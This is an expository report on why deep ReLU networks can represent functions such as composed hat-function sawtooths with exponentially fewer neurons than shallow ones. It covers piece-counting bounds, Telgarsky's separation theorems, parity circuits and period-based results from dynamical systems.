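# Depth versus width in ReLU networks: what repeated composition saves, and when

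## What do depth, width and size mean in a ReLU network?

A ReLU network computes a function by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Adding neurons to a layer makes the network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper. For some functions, a deep network needs far fewer neurons than a wide, shallow one. For example, a network with 20 layers of two neurons each, 40 neurons in all, can exactly compute a sawtooth on the interval from 0 to 1 with 2^20, or 1,048,576, straight pieces. A network with a single layer needs at least 1,048,575 neurons to compute the same function.

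The deep network needs fewer neurons because it repeats one operation. Each pair of neurons applies the same hat-shaped function to the output of the previous pair, which doubles the number of linear pieces. After m applications, the deep network has used about 2m neurons to produce a sawtooth that would take a shallow network about 2^m. Sawtooths are rarely useful in themselves, so most of the theory of depth and width is about which more useful functions show the same gap, and when that gap shrinks or disappears.

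### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace the model to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 proposed simple threshold units as a description of biological neurons. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

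A hidden layer is a row of ReLU neurons that all take the previous row's outputs as input; the first row takes the network's input. The output step follows the last hidden layer and computes a weighted sum plus a constant, with no ReLU. Depth is the number of hidden layers plus one for the output step. Width is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer, and size is the total number of neurons in all hidden layers. The 40-neuron network above has depth 21, width 2 and size 40. The shallow network we compared it with has depth 2, and its width and size are both about a million.

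Two neurons in one hidden layer are enough to show what such a network computes. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the hat function as

h(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2), for x between 0 and 1.

Both neurons take the same input x. The first outputs 2x, and the second outputs 0 until x passes 1/2 and 4x − 2 after that. The output step subtracts the second from the first. At x = 0.3 the neurons give 0.6 and 0, so the output is 0.6. At x = 0.75 they give 1.5 and 1, so the output is 0.5. In general, the output is 2x to the left of 1/2 and 2x − (4x − 2) = 2 − 2x to the right. The graph rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

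The graph consists of straight pieces because a bend can appear only where some neuron switches between zero and positive. Between switches, the network only adds and subtracts affine functions (each a multiple of x plus a constant), so the result is also affine.

Published figures for depth need converting, because authors count layers differently. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, include the output step, as this report does, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Petersen and Zech count only hidden layers and give the same network depth 1. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, applies one more ReLU to each hat, which makes the function zero outside the interval and adds a layer each time. The sawtooth with 2^20 pieces therefore has depth 21 by the first convention, depth 20 by the second and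 40 layers in Telgarsky's construction. The meaning of "size" also varies, and Petersen and Zech use it for the number of adjustable parameters. The 40-neuron network has 100 nonzero weights and biases, and the single-layer one has about three million, so here the gap remains whether one counts neurons or parameters.

### One bend per neuron

With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron contributes a multiple of max(0, wx + b). That function has one bend, at x = −b/w, or none if w = 0. The sum over n neurons is affine wherever all n terms are affine, so it has at most n bends and therefore at most n + 1 affine pieces.

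Nothing much better than this limit is wrong with a single layer, because it can place those bends anywhere. Suppose a continuous function f on [0, 1] has N straight pieces with slopes s_1, …, s_N and bends at t_1, …, t_(N−1). Then

f(x) = f(0) + s_1 max(0, x) + (s_2 − s_1) max(0, x − t_1) + … + (s_N − s_(N−1)) max(0, x − t_(N−1)).

In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the first neuron sets the initial slope and each later one changes the slope at one bend. The network therefore needs roughly one neuron per linear piece, whatever the function's shape, so a sawtooth with 2^20 pieces needs either 2^20 − 1 or 2^20 neurons.

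With several inputs, a neuron switches along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue, and the pieces become regions. But along any straight path through the input space, the total inside a first-layer neuron is an affine function of the distance travelled, so the limit of n + 1 pieces holds there too. A theorem about networks with one input can therefore have consequences for networks with many.

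### Any continuous function, at a price

By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. Mukherjee and Talukdar recount that George Cybenko, Ken-Ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik and colleagues all proved versions of it for S-shaped activations in 1989, using quite different methods. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous activation suffices exactly when it is not a polynomial, which includes the ReLU.

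The theorem is easy to believe for one input, because we can join closely spaced points on the target's graph with line segments and build the result using the formula above. The number of segments depends on how steep the target is. For neurons that compute a step instead of a ReLU, Mukherjee and Talukdar show that C/ε neurons, rounded up, keep the error below ε everywhere on [0, 1], where C is the target's steepest slope (its Lipschitz constant). The sawtooth with 2^m pieces has slope 2^m, so the number of neurons in this guarantee also grows exponentially with m.

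In a standard construction with two hidden layers, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The construction divides the unit cube into cells of side δ, small enough that the target function barely changes within a cell, and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. For ten inputs and δ = 0.1, that is ten billion. But Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that if a function's high frequencies are weak enough, one hidden layer of n + 1 neurons with S-shaped activation functions can bring the average squared error below a constant divided by n, a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs.

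A network of depth 2 can represent nearly anything if its width is exponential, so the dispute is over how large a shallow network must be. For this reason, *The role of depth* (2022), a set of lecture notes from NYU Tandon, compares only networks of "reasonable width".

### Measures of error

The size a network needs depends on how closely it has to match its target, and theorems use several standards. The strictest is exact representation, which means the network equals the target at every point. Maximum error is the largest gap between them at any point. L1 error is the average gap, and squared L2 error is the average of the squared gap. With many inputs, authors often weight these averages by a probability distribution. Classification error depends only on labels. Telgarsky labels a point 1 where the function is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, then measures the share of points with the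 wrong label.

Approximating the sawtooth by the constant 1/2 takes no neurons. However many teeth the sawtooth has, the maximum error is 1/2, the L1 error is 1/4, the squared L2 error is 1/12, and half the labels are wrong. Telgarsky (2016) proves in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that small shallow networks have an L1 error of at least 1/64 on a function of this kind. This bound should be compared with the constant's L1 error of 1/4.

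Lower bounds are harder to prove under some of these standards than under others. On the unit interval, the L1 error is never larger than the maximum error, and its square is never larger than the squared L2 error. A lower bound of 1/64 on the L1 error therefore implies a maximum error of at least 1/64 and a squared L2 error of at least 1/4096. A lower bound on the maximum or L2 error does not imply a comparable bound on the L1 error. A lower bound for exact representation can be nearly useless for approximation, so counting pieces is only the first step in proving that a function is hard to approximate. If the big sawtooth is shrunk to a thousandth of its height, it still has 2^20 pieces, and a single-layer network still needs about a million neurons to reproduce it exactly, but the zero function is within 0.001 of it everywhere.

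Two functions can be almost equal and still disagree on every label, if one stays just above 1/2 and the other just below. To derive a lower bound on L1 error from disagreement on labels, Telgarsky therefore needs a target that crosses 1/2 by a clear distance and at even spacing, as the sawtooth does.

### What a depth separation has to prove

A depth separation is a theorem with three ingredients: a target function, a deep network that computes or approximates it cheaply, and a lower bound on the size of every shallower network that comes within some fixed error. The target is usually a whole family, one function for each value of a parameter such as m, because "exponentially many neurons" means nothing for a single function. (NYU Tandon also applies the term to data sets that only deeper networks can memorise.)

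The lower bound is the hard part of a depth separation because it must hold for every possible choice of weights. Neither a large shallow construction nor a shallow network that failed in training is evidence for it. For the upper bound, it is enough to show that a small deep network exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes approximation theory as the study of what networks can represent before training is considered, and a depth separation concerns only that question.

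Separations also differ in the gap between the two depths. Telgarsky compares networks of about 2k^3 layers with networks of at most k layers. The ideal is a gap of one layer. Complexity theorists have had such results since the 1980s for Boolean circuits, which compute with bits rather than real numbers.

### Parity and Boolean circuits

All these theorems are modeled on a 1986 result by Johan Håstad about parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its n input bits are 1. His result concerns circuits of AND and OR gates, where each gate can have any number of inputs and negations are not counted. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

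The proof that depth-2 circuits need exponentially many gates to compute parity is short, and *PARITY ∉ AC0* (Shafer, 2018) gives it in full. Take a circuit that is an OR of ANDs, without useless gates. If an AND gate ignored one of the bits, flipping that bit on an input the gate accepts would change the parity, but the gate and therefore the circuit would still output 1. So every AND gate reads all n bits and accepts exactly one input string. Half of the 2^n strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates and one OR gate. An AND of ORs needs the same number of gates. For 20 bits that is 524,289 gates. A deeper circuit can combine the bits two at a time in a tree, using three gates for each of the 19 combinations, or 57 gates in total.

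For greater depths, Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* removes one layer at a time by fixing a random selection of the inputs to random bits. The function on the remaining inputs is still parity or its negation, but the circuit becomes simpler. The main lemma shows that, with high probability, an AND of small ORs can then be rewritten as an OR of small ANDs. That OR merges with the layer of ORs above it, so the circuit loses a layer without growing much. Repeating this reduces the problem to depth 2.

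A circuit of fixed depth d therefore needs at least 2^(δ n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where δ is a positive constant that depends only on d. Circuits of nearly that size exist. For a million bits, n^(1/(d−1)) is 1,000 at depth 3, 100 at depth 4 and 10 at depth 7, so each added layer cuts the exponent sharply. Håstad also proved that, for every k, some functions have linear-size circuits of depth k but need exponential size at depth k − 1.

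These bounds are for exact computation. In *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, Håstad (2012) later covered approximation, measured by classification error, and showed that a small circuit of fixed depth agrees with parity on only an exponentially small fraction more than half of all inputs.

Telgarsky himself compares the sawtooth to parity. Parity is one of the basic waves of Fourier analysis on bits, and a sawtooth is a wave on the real line with its curves straightened. But parity doesn't separate deep ReLU networks from shallow ones, because it depends only on the sum of the bits. A zigzag with n pieces, going up and down between 0 and 1 as the sum runs from 0 to n, computes it exactly. By the formula above, one hidden layer of n neurons is enough, so 20 neurons can handle 20 bits. A function that a single hidden layer can't compute at a practical size has to bend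 far more often than that.

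## How does composing a hat function m times give 2^m linear pieces?

The hat function covers the whole range from 0 to 1 on each of its two linear pieces. When its output becomes the input of a second hat, the second hat goes through its complete rise and fall twice, once while the first is rising and once while it is falling. The composition therefore has four linear pieces, and each further composition doubles the number.

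For composing hats, it helps to move the factors 2 and 4 in the earlier formula outside the ReLU:

h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

The hat function h still equals 2x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − 2x after it. The sawtooth h_m is h applied m times, so h_3(x) = h(h(h(x))).

### The first three sawtooths

In h(h(x)), the inner hat bends at x = 1/2. The outer hat bends where its own input, h(x), equals 1/2, which happens at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. These three points divide the interval into four parts:

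| x | h(x) | h_2(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 2x, at most 1/2 | 2(2x) = 4x |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2x, at least 1/2 | 2 − 2(2x) = 2 − 4x |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 − 2x, at least 1/2 | 2 − 2(2 − 2x) = 4x − 2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 2 − 2x, at most 1/2 | 2(2 − 2x) = 4 − 4x |

h_2 takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so it has two teeth. Applying the hat a third time adds a bend wherever h_2 equals 1/2, which is at x = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The result, h_3, alternates between 0 and 1 at successive multiples of 1/8, so it has four teeth and eight linear pieces, with slopes of 8 and −8.

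One of Telgarsky's two ways to picture the doubling is to apply the hat h after any function g from [0,1] to [0,1], giving h(g(x)). This changes only the heights on g's graph. The part above 1/2 folds down over the line at height 1/2, and then the whole graph stretches to twice its height. Old peaks at height 1 become troughs at 0, and every point where g crossed 1/2 becomes a new peak.

Applying the hat before g, as in g(h(x)), changes only the horizontal positions of points on the graph of g. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, h(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the left half of the new graph is a copy of g at half the width. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, h(x) goes back from 1 to 0, so the right half is the mirror image of that copy. Telgarsky calls h the mirror map for this reason. Applying the hat before h_m gives the same function as applying it after, since h_m(h(x)) and h(h_m(x)) both equal h_(m+1)(x).

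The mirror picture gives a short proof by induction that h_m has 2^m affine pieces of equal width, which alternately rise from 0 to 1 and fall from 1 to 0, starting with a rise. This holds for m = 1. If it holds for h_m, then the left half of h_(m+1), which is h_m(2x), has 2^m pieces that start with a rise and end with a fall. The right half, h_m(2 − 2x), is the mirror image of the left, so it also has 2^m pieces that start with a rise and end with a fall. At x = 1/2 a fall meets a rise, so the two pieces there don't merge, and h_(m+1) has 2^(m+1) pieces in all.

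Some authors count pieces on the whole line instead of on [0,1]. Zhao counts four pieces in the hat because his version is 0 on both sides of the interval. The two-neuron formula above is negative for x greater than 1, but applying the hat again maps every negative number to 0. So for m ≥ 2, h_m is also 0 outside the interval and has 2^m + 2 pieces on the whole line.

### What each layer costs

Call the hat's two neurons u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1/2), so that the output step computes 2u − 4v. The next hat needs this number as its input, but no neuron has to hold it. The neurons of the next layer start by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. They can therefore compute

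u′ = ReLU(2u − 4v) and v′ = ReLU(2u − 4v − 1/2)

directly from u and v. Merging every output step with the following layer in this way leaves m hidden layers of two neurons and one output step at the end. The network has 2m neurons and 5m nonzero weights and biases.

On [0,1] the neuron u never switches, because its total is never negative. It only carries a value forward, so all the bends come from v. In layer k, v switches wherever h_(k−1) crosses 1/2, which happens once on each of that function's 2^(k−1) pieces. The first layer therefore adds one bend, the second two and the third four, giving h_m a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 bends. In the 20-layer network, the last v has 524,288 switching points, while a neuron in a single hidden layer has only one.

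The function h_m has 2^m − 1 bends, and each neuron supplies at most one, so a single hidden layer needs at least 2^m − 1 neurons. The exact number is 2^m. With only 2^m − 1 neurons, each would have to supply exactly one bend, where the slope changes by 2^(m+1) or −2^(m+1). A neuron adds no slope on one side of its bend, so it would add 2^(m+1) or −2^(m+1) on the other, and all the network's slopes would be multiples of 2^(m+1). The slopes of h_m are 2^m and −2^m, which are not multiples of 2^(m+1).

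The number of arithmetic operations also grows linearly with m in the deep network and exponentially in the single-layer network. Each hidden layer after the first uses four multiplications, three additions or subtractions, and two comparisons with zero. The first layer and the output step use three operations each, so the deep network uses 9m − 3 operations in total. The single-layer network uses about four per neuron, for a total of 4·2^m − 2.

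| m | Linear pieces | Neurons, deep | Neurons, one hidden layer | Operations, deep | Operations, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 32 | 42 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,024 | 87 | 4,094 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 177 | 4,194,302 |

Depth saves no neurons until m = 3. The deep and shallow networks both need two neurons for m = 1 and four for m = 2, but for m = 3 the deep network needs six and the shallow one needs eight.

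Other published counts for the deep network are higher. The extra ReLU in Telgarsky's 2015 construction adds a second layer and a third neuron to each hat, for a total of 2m layers and 3m neurons. Mukherjee and Talukdar list the 2016 network at 2k^3 + 8 layers and 3k^3 + 12 neurons, which is k^3 + 4 hats with two layers and three neurons each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give 3n + 4 neurons for a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. That sawtooth has 2^(n+1) pieces, so it takes n + 1 hats, or 3n + 3 neurons at three per hat. The remaining neuron may be the input or output unit. With the merged layers, 2n + 2 neurons are enough.

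All the hidden layers after the first use the same weights and biases, so a program can store one hat and run it m times. This is a recurrent network, and its number of parameters doesn't grow with m. It saves storage but not time, because the m steps still run one after another. Telgarsky compares three kinds of classifier on 2^k evenly spaced points with alternating labels 0 and 1. To classify the points correctly, a weighted vote of one-threshold rules needs exponentially many parameters in k, a deep network needs linearly many, and a recurrent network needs a constant number.

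### Reading binary digits

Each application of the hat h drops the leading binary digit of x and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others. If x is 0.b_1b_2b_3… in binary, then b_1 is 0 in the left half of the interval and 1 in the right half. When b_1 is 0, h(x) = 2x, and doubling moves the binary point one place to the right, which leaves 0.b_2b_3…. When b_1 is 1, doubling gives 1.b_2b_3…, so h(x) = 2 − 2x = 1 − 0.b_2b_3…. Since 1 is 0.111… in binary, this subtraction turns each remaining 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0.

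Take x = 2/9, which is 0.001110 in binary with those six digits repeating forever:

- The leading digit is 0. Dropping it leaves 0.011100…, which is 4/9.
- The leading digit is 0 again. Dropping it leaves 0.111000…, which is 8/9.
- Now the leading digit is 1. Dropping it leaves 0.110001…, and complementing gives 0.001110…, which is 2/9 again.

The ordinary formula agrees: h(8/9) = 2 − 16/9 = 2/9.

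Because successive complements cancel, we can find h_m(x) by dropping the first m binary digits of x and complementing the rest only if the m-th digit is 1. If x has only m binary digits, the rest are all zeros, so h_m(x) equals the m-th digit. The network can therefore distinguish inputs only 2^−m apart, using one layer per digit. An error in x can also grow by a factor of up to 2^m through the layers, because the slope of h_m is ±2^m.

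The same process simplifies the problem of labeling the alternating points. With 2^k points, the hat sends i/2^k and its mirror image 1 − i/2^k to the same place. Their labels agree because i and 2^k − i are either both even or both odd. After one layer, the problem is therefore an alternating problem of half the size, with one extra point at 1. Telgarsky writes that a few more neurons in a shallow network correct the labels of a few more points, while a few more in a deep network can correct a constant fraction of all the points.

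### Other hats

Telgarsky's 2016 paper considers any continuous function on [0,1] that rises strictly from 0 to 1 and then falls strictly back to 0, so the peak can be off-center and the sides can be curved. On each side of the peak, the function takes every value between 0 and 1 exactly once, so a second copy applied to its output rises and falls fully on each side. Composing k copies gives 2^(k−1) peaks. The parabola 4x(1 − x) meets these conditions, though it produces smooth waves instead of linear pieces. If the function has t full-height peaks instead of one, composing k copies gives 2^(k−1)·t^k peaks.

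A straight-sided hat with its peak at x = a still takes two neurons:

h_a(x) = ReLU(x)/a − ReLU(x − a)/(a(1 − a)).

With a = 1/4, the slopes are 4 and −4/3. Composing this hat with itself gives four full-height pieces, as before, but their widths are 1/16, 3/16, 9/16 and 3/16. The imbalance grows with depth. After 20 compositions there are still 2^20 pieces, the narrowest about a trillionth of the interval wide and the widest about 0.3% of it. The uneven widths make no difference to exact representation. But if error is averaged over the interval, a shallow network could ignore the narrowest pieces with almost no increase in error.

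Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, choose the positions of the peaks freely in each layer. They also allow w neurons per layer, which together compute a zigzag with w full-height pieces. Composing k such zigzags gives w^k pieces, wherever the bends are. Telgarsky had said in his 2015 paper that a weakness of his result was that it covered only a countable list of functions, one for each k. The zigzags form a continuous family, with w − 1 adjustable bends in every layer.

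The number of linear pieces a fixed number of neurons gives depends on how they are divided into layers. Twelve neurons in one layer give 12 pieces, while three layers of four give 4^3 = 64, four layers of three give 3^4 = 81, and six layers of two give 2^6 = 64. Three neurons per layer do slightly better than two, but going from one layer to several makes a much bigger difference.

### Folding in several dimensions

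With more than one input, a layer can fold the input space along several directions at once. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) starts with the map that replaces both coordinates of a point in the plane with their absolute values. This map folds the plane along both axes, laying all four quadrants on top of one another. Whatever later layers compute on that one quadrant appears in all four, mirrored across the axes. Another fold can then double the folded plane over again.

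Their general construction divides the neurons of each layer into equal groups, one for each input coordinate. A group of p neurons computes the zigzag ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − …, which maps each of the p unit-length pieces of [0, p] onto [0, 1]. The alternating sum merges into the following layer, as 2u − 4v did above. With d inputs, one layer therefore folds p^d unit cubes onto one. The last hidden layer cuts the folded cube into as many regions as it can, and each cut appears in every copy.

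For example, in a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of four neurons, each of the first nine layers can fold both coordinates in two. Each of these layers multiplies the number of copies of the unit square by four, which gives 4^9 = 262,144 copies. The four neurons in the last layer cut the square along four lines into 11 regions, so the network then has at least 262,144 × 11 = 2,883,584 linear regions. A single hidden layer of 40 neurons divides the plane into at most 821 regions.

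Folds don't have to follow the axes or preserve lengths, so the copies can differ in size and orientation, but they still repeat the same pattern. Montúfar and colleagues point out that these functions are complicated but rigid, because the same few weights determine the function in every region. The 40-neuron sawtooth has a million pieces but only 100 nonzero parameters, so the slopes of its pieces can't all be set independently. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks generalise to new data.

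### When composition stops adding pieces

The height of the peak matters much more than its position. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues, 2019) keeps the hat's two neurons but halves their output weights, from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2, so the function peaks at 1/2 instead of 1. Its outputs all lie between 0 and 1/2, and it leaves inputs in that range unchanged. Applying it repeatedly therefore gives the same function as applying it once, with two linear pieces at any depth.

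To tell the two cases apart, they use the period of a point, a concept from dynamical systems. A point has period n under a function f if n is the smallest number of applications of f that brings it back to where it started. The points it visits form a cycle. The hat has a point of period 3, since 2/9 goes to 4/9, then 8/9, then back to 2/9, as in the binary example.

A point of period 3 is enough to force exponential growth. The hat sends 2/9 to 4/9, 4/9 to 8/9, and 8/9 back to 2/9. Let A be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and B the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. Because the hat is continuous, its image of each interval includes every value between the images of the endpoints. The image of A therefore covers B, and the image of B covers both A and B.

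Now count how often the graph of f^t, the t-fold composition, crosses from one end of A to the other, and likewise for B. Call these numbers a_t and b_t. One more application of f turns each crossing of A into at least one crossing of B, and each crossing of B into at least one crossing of both. Therefore

a_(t+1) ≥ b_t and b_(t+1) ≥ a_t + b_t.

Starting from a_0 = b_0 = 1, the lower bounds for b_t are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. These are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of consecutive terms approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

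The argument depends only on the hat's continuity and its values at three points. The same minimum growth rate therefore holds for every continuous function from an interval to itself that has a point of period 3 (in some cases A and B swap roles). For 20 compositions, the argument guarantees at least 17,711 crossings of B, while the hat makes 1,048,576.

Other periods lead to a similar result through a theorem that Oleksandr Sharkovsky published in 1964. He ordered the positive whole numbers by putting the odd numbers from 3 up first, then their doubles (6, 10, 14 and so on), then their multiples by 4, 8 and higher powers of two, and finally the powers of two in descending order down to 1. If a continuous function on an interval has a point of some period, it also has points of every period later in the order. Period 3 comes first, so it implies all the others. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke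 independently proved that special case in 1975.

Chatziafratis and colleagues showed in 2019 that any period other than a power of two forces the number of crossings to grow exponentially. Their guaranteed growth rate was about 1.38 for period 5 and fell towards 1 as the odd period got longer. *Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* (Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas, 2020) raised the rate for period 5 to 1.513 by including more of the cases in which one interval covers another. For an odd period p, the new rate is the largest solution of λ^p − 2λ^(p−2) − 1 = 0, which always exceeds the square root of 2, about 1.414. The paper also gives a piecewise-linear function for each odd period whose crossings grow at exactly this rate, so the bound cannot be improved from the period alone.

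If all the periods are powers of two, growth can be slow. The function 1 − x has period 2, and its compositions alternate between 1 − x and x. A less obvious example from the 2019 paper is defined on the interval from 1 to 4:

- f(x) = 5 − x for x from 1 to 2
- f(x) = 7 − 2x for x from 2 to 3
- f(x) = x − 2 for x from 3 to 4.

Suppose a function on [1, 4] sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and is linear between these points. It maps the outer intervals, [1, 2] and [3, 4], linearly onto each other, and only the middle interval, [2, 3], maps onto more than one interval. Each further composition therefore adds just one linear piece, so 20 compositions give 22 pieces. The function is as steep as the hat on the middle interval, so steepness alone is not enough to make the pieces multiply.

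### The order of a cycle and the height of the teeth

The order in which a cycle visits its points matters as well as its length. Sanford and Chatziafratis (2021), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem*, compare two functions with a single peak and a cycle through the same four points. One visits the points in increasing order, from 1/5 to 2/5 to 3/5 to 4/5, and then returns to 1/5. Its compositions gain pieces at a rate of at least 1.839, more than a cycle of length 3 guarantees. The other goes from 1/5 to 3/5 to 2/5 to 4/5 and back to 1/5. If it is symmetric and has no cycle of length 8, a network with one hidden layer can approximate its k-fold composition to within ε at every point with on the order of k^3/ε neurons.

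These are the minimum growth rates that different cycles guarantee:

| Cycle length | Any cycle of this length | A cycle in increasing order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| 4 | no exponential growth guaranteed | 1.839 |
| 5 | 1.513 | 1.928 |
| 7 | 1.466 | 1.984 |
| 10 | (not covered by the odd-period formula) | 1.999 |

A function with a single peak cannot exceed a rate of 2, and a longer increasing cycle guarantees a rate closer to 2. For every length p, the hat has an increasing cycle that starts at 2/(2^p + 1), doubles p − 1 times, and then returns to the start. For p = 3, this is the cycle 2/9, 4/9, 8/9.

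A function with exponentially many pieces can still be easy to approximate. The crossing argument is based on how often the graph passes from one point of a cycle to the next, and those points may be very close together. For any ε > 0, Sanford and Chatziafratis construct a single-peaked function with a 3-cycle whose compositions oscillate exponentially often, but with oscillations no higher than ε. A one-hidden-layer network of constant width can approximate such a composition to within ε. They prove that this cannot happen for symmetric, concave, single-peaked functions with an increasing cycle, because their oscillations stay at least 1/18 high however many times the function is composed.

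Average error depends on the width of a function's oscillations as well as their height. If the steepest slope of f is L, its t-fold composition has slope at most L^t, so each crossing of a fixed vertical gap spans a horizontal distance of at least a constant divided by L^t. If the number of crossings grows like ρ^t, L must be at least ρ for them to fit in the interval. When L equals ρ, as it does for the hat, where both are 2, the crossings occupy a fixed share of the interval. Chatziafratis and colleagues use this in their 2020 paper to show that small shallow networks have a constant L1 error. When L is larger than ρ, that share can shrink with every composition.

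This theory applies to functions already written as repeated compositions of one map. Given the points of a cycle, anyone can check the cycle by evaluating the map once at each point. But in 2019 Chatziafratis and colleagues said that existing techniques seemed unable to find the period behind a practical prediction task.

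## Why does a shallow network need exponentially many neurons for the same function?

A wider layer adds more functions together, while an extra layer composes functions. Adding two functions at most adds their numbers of linear pieces, but composing them can multiply those numbers. A network with few layers and a moderate number of neurons therefore computes a function with few pieces, which can't closely match a sawtooth with many teeth. With one hidden layer, representing the sawtooth h_m exactly takes 2^m neurons. Counting pieces layer by layer extends this result to any number of layers, and to networks that only approximate the sawtooth.

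### Adding and composing pieces

Suppose f and g are continuous piecewise linear functions of one input, with s and t linear pieces respectively. The sum f + g can bend only where f or g bends. Since f has s − 1 bends and g has t − 1, the sum has at most s + t − 1 pieces. Most proofs use the slightly looser bound s + t.

If f has s linear pieces and g has t, then f(g(x)) has at most st pieces. On each piece of g, the value g(x) increases, decreases or stays constant, so it crosses each of the s − 1 bends of f at most once. Each piece of g therefore produces at most s pieces of f(g(x)). The composition reaches st pieces only if every piece of g crosses all the bends of f, as both sides of the hat do.

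In a ReLU network with l hidden layers of width w, each first-layer neuron is a function of the input with at most two straight pieces. A second-layer neuron adds up w such functions, giving at most 2w pieces, and then applies the ReLU, which has two pieces and so at most doubles the count to 4w. Each further layer multiplies the limit by 2w, and the output step adds up w neurons, so the whole network has at most (2w)^l pieces. Telgarsky proved in 2015 that the limit is (tw)^l for any activation function made of t straight pieces, so using a more complicated piecewise-linear activation changes the base but not the exponent.

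With 100 neurons, the limit is 200 pieces for one layer, 10,000 for two layers of 50, and about 102 million for five layers of 20.

These limits are slightly higher than necessary because the sum rule treats the bends of different neurons as unrelated. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they inherit the same bends. If we cut the interval [0,1] wherever any neuron in the earlier layers switches, the total inside each neuron of the next layer is affine between two cuts, so that neuron switches at most once there. The w neurons therefore divide each interval into at most w + 1 parts, and l layers give at most (w + 1)^l pieces. The zigzags of Arora and colleagues have w^l pieces, so this limit can't be lowered much.

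### From missed teeth to an error

A network with too few linear pieces cannot represent the sawtooth exactly. It can still approximate the sawtooth well unless leaving out the missing pieces causes a large error, so the argument relies on the teeth being equally tall and equally wide.

The sawtooth h_m has 2^(m−1) teeth. A function g with p pieces has p − 1 bends, so at least 2^(m−1) − (p − 1) of the teeth contain no bend of g. On each of those teeth, g is a straight line. Arora and colleagues calculated that no straight line fits a tooth better, in average error, than the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/4 on average. The L1 error of g is therefore at least

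1/4 × (1 − (p − 1)/2^(m−1)).

The function h_20 has 524,288 teeth. A network with two hidden layers of 300 neurons each has at most 301^2 = 90,601 linear pieces, so its L1 error in approximating h_20 is at least 0.206. Approximating h_20 by the constant 1/2 gives an error of 0.25, so the 600 neurons reduce that error by less than a fifth. A network with twenty layers computes h_20 exactly with 40 neurons.

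A similar argument works for labels. Take n evenly spaced points with alternating labels 0 and 1, and let g assign the label 1 wherever g(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. The assigned label changes at most once on each of g's p pieces, so the points fall into at most p + 1 runs that each get a single label. The correct labels alternate within a run of q points, so at least (q − 1)/2 of them are wrongly labeled. Over all the runs, g mislabels at least (n − p − 1)/2 points. With 1,024 points and 100 pieces, that is at least 462 errors, or 45%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

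### Telgarsky's theorems

Telgarsky's 2015 theorem is about labels. For any positive whole number k, take the 2^k points 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k and so on, with alternating labels. A ReLU network with 2k layers of two nodes labels every point correctly. Any network with l layers of width at most

2^((k−3)/l − 1)

mislabels at least 1/6 of them.

The width condition means that (2w)^l is at most an eighth of the number of points. For k = 23, there are 8,388,608 points, so the theorem covers every network with one layer of up to 524,288 neurons, two layers of up to 512 each, or five layers of up to 8 each. With the merged layers described earlier, a network with 23 hidden layers and 46 neurons in total makes no errors.

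The 1/6 figure is conservative because Telgarsky's proof also covers activations that jump and uses a loose count of mistakes. For ReLU networks, counting runs as above gives an error of almost 7/16 under the same condition. Even when the number of layers grows slowly with k, the network still needs many neurons per layer. For k = 103, ten layers of 512 neurons are not enough.

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem uses L1 error instead of labels and covers any number of inputs. For every k ≥ 1, there is a ReLU network with 2k^3 + 8 layers and 3k^3 + 12 nodes that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k nodes can approximate with an L1 error below 1/64. The target is the hat composed k^3 + 4 times and applied to the first input only. If the other inputs are held fixed, the shallow network has only one input, so the counting argument applies. Averaging over all values of the other inputs then extends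 the error bound to the whole cube.

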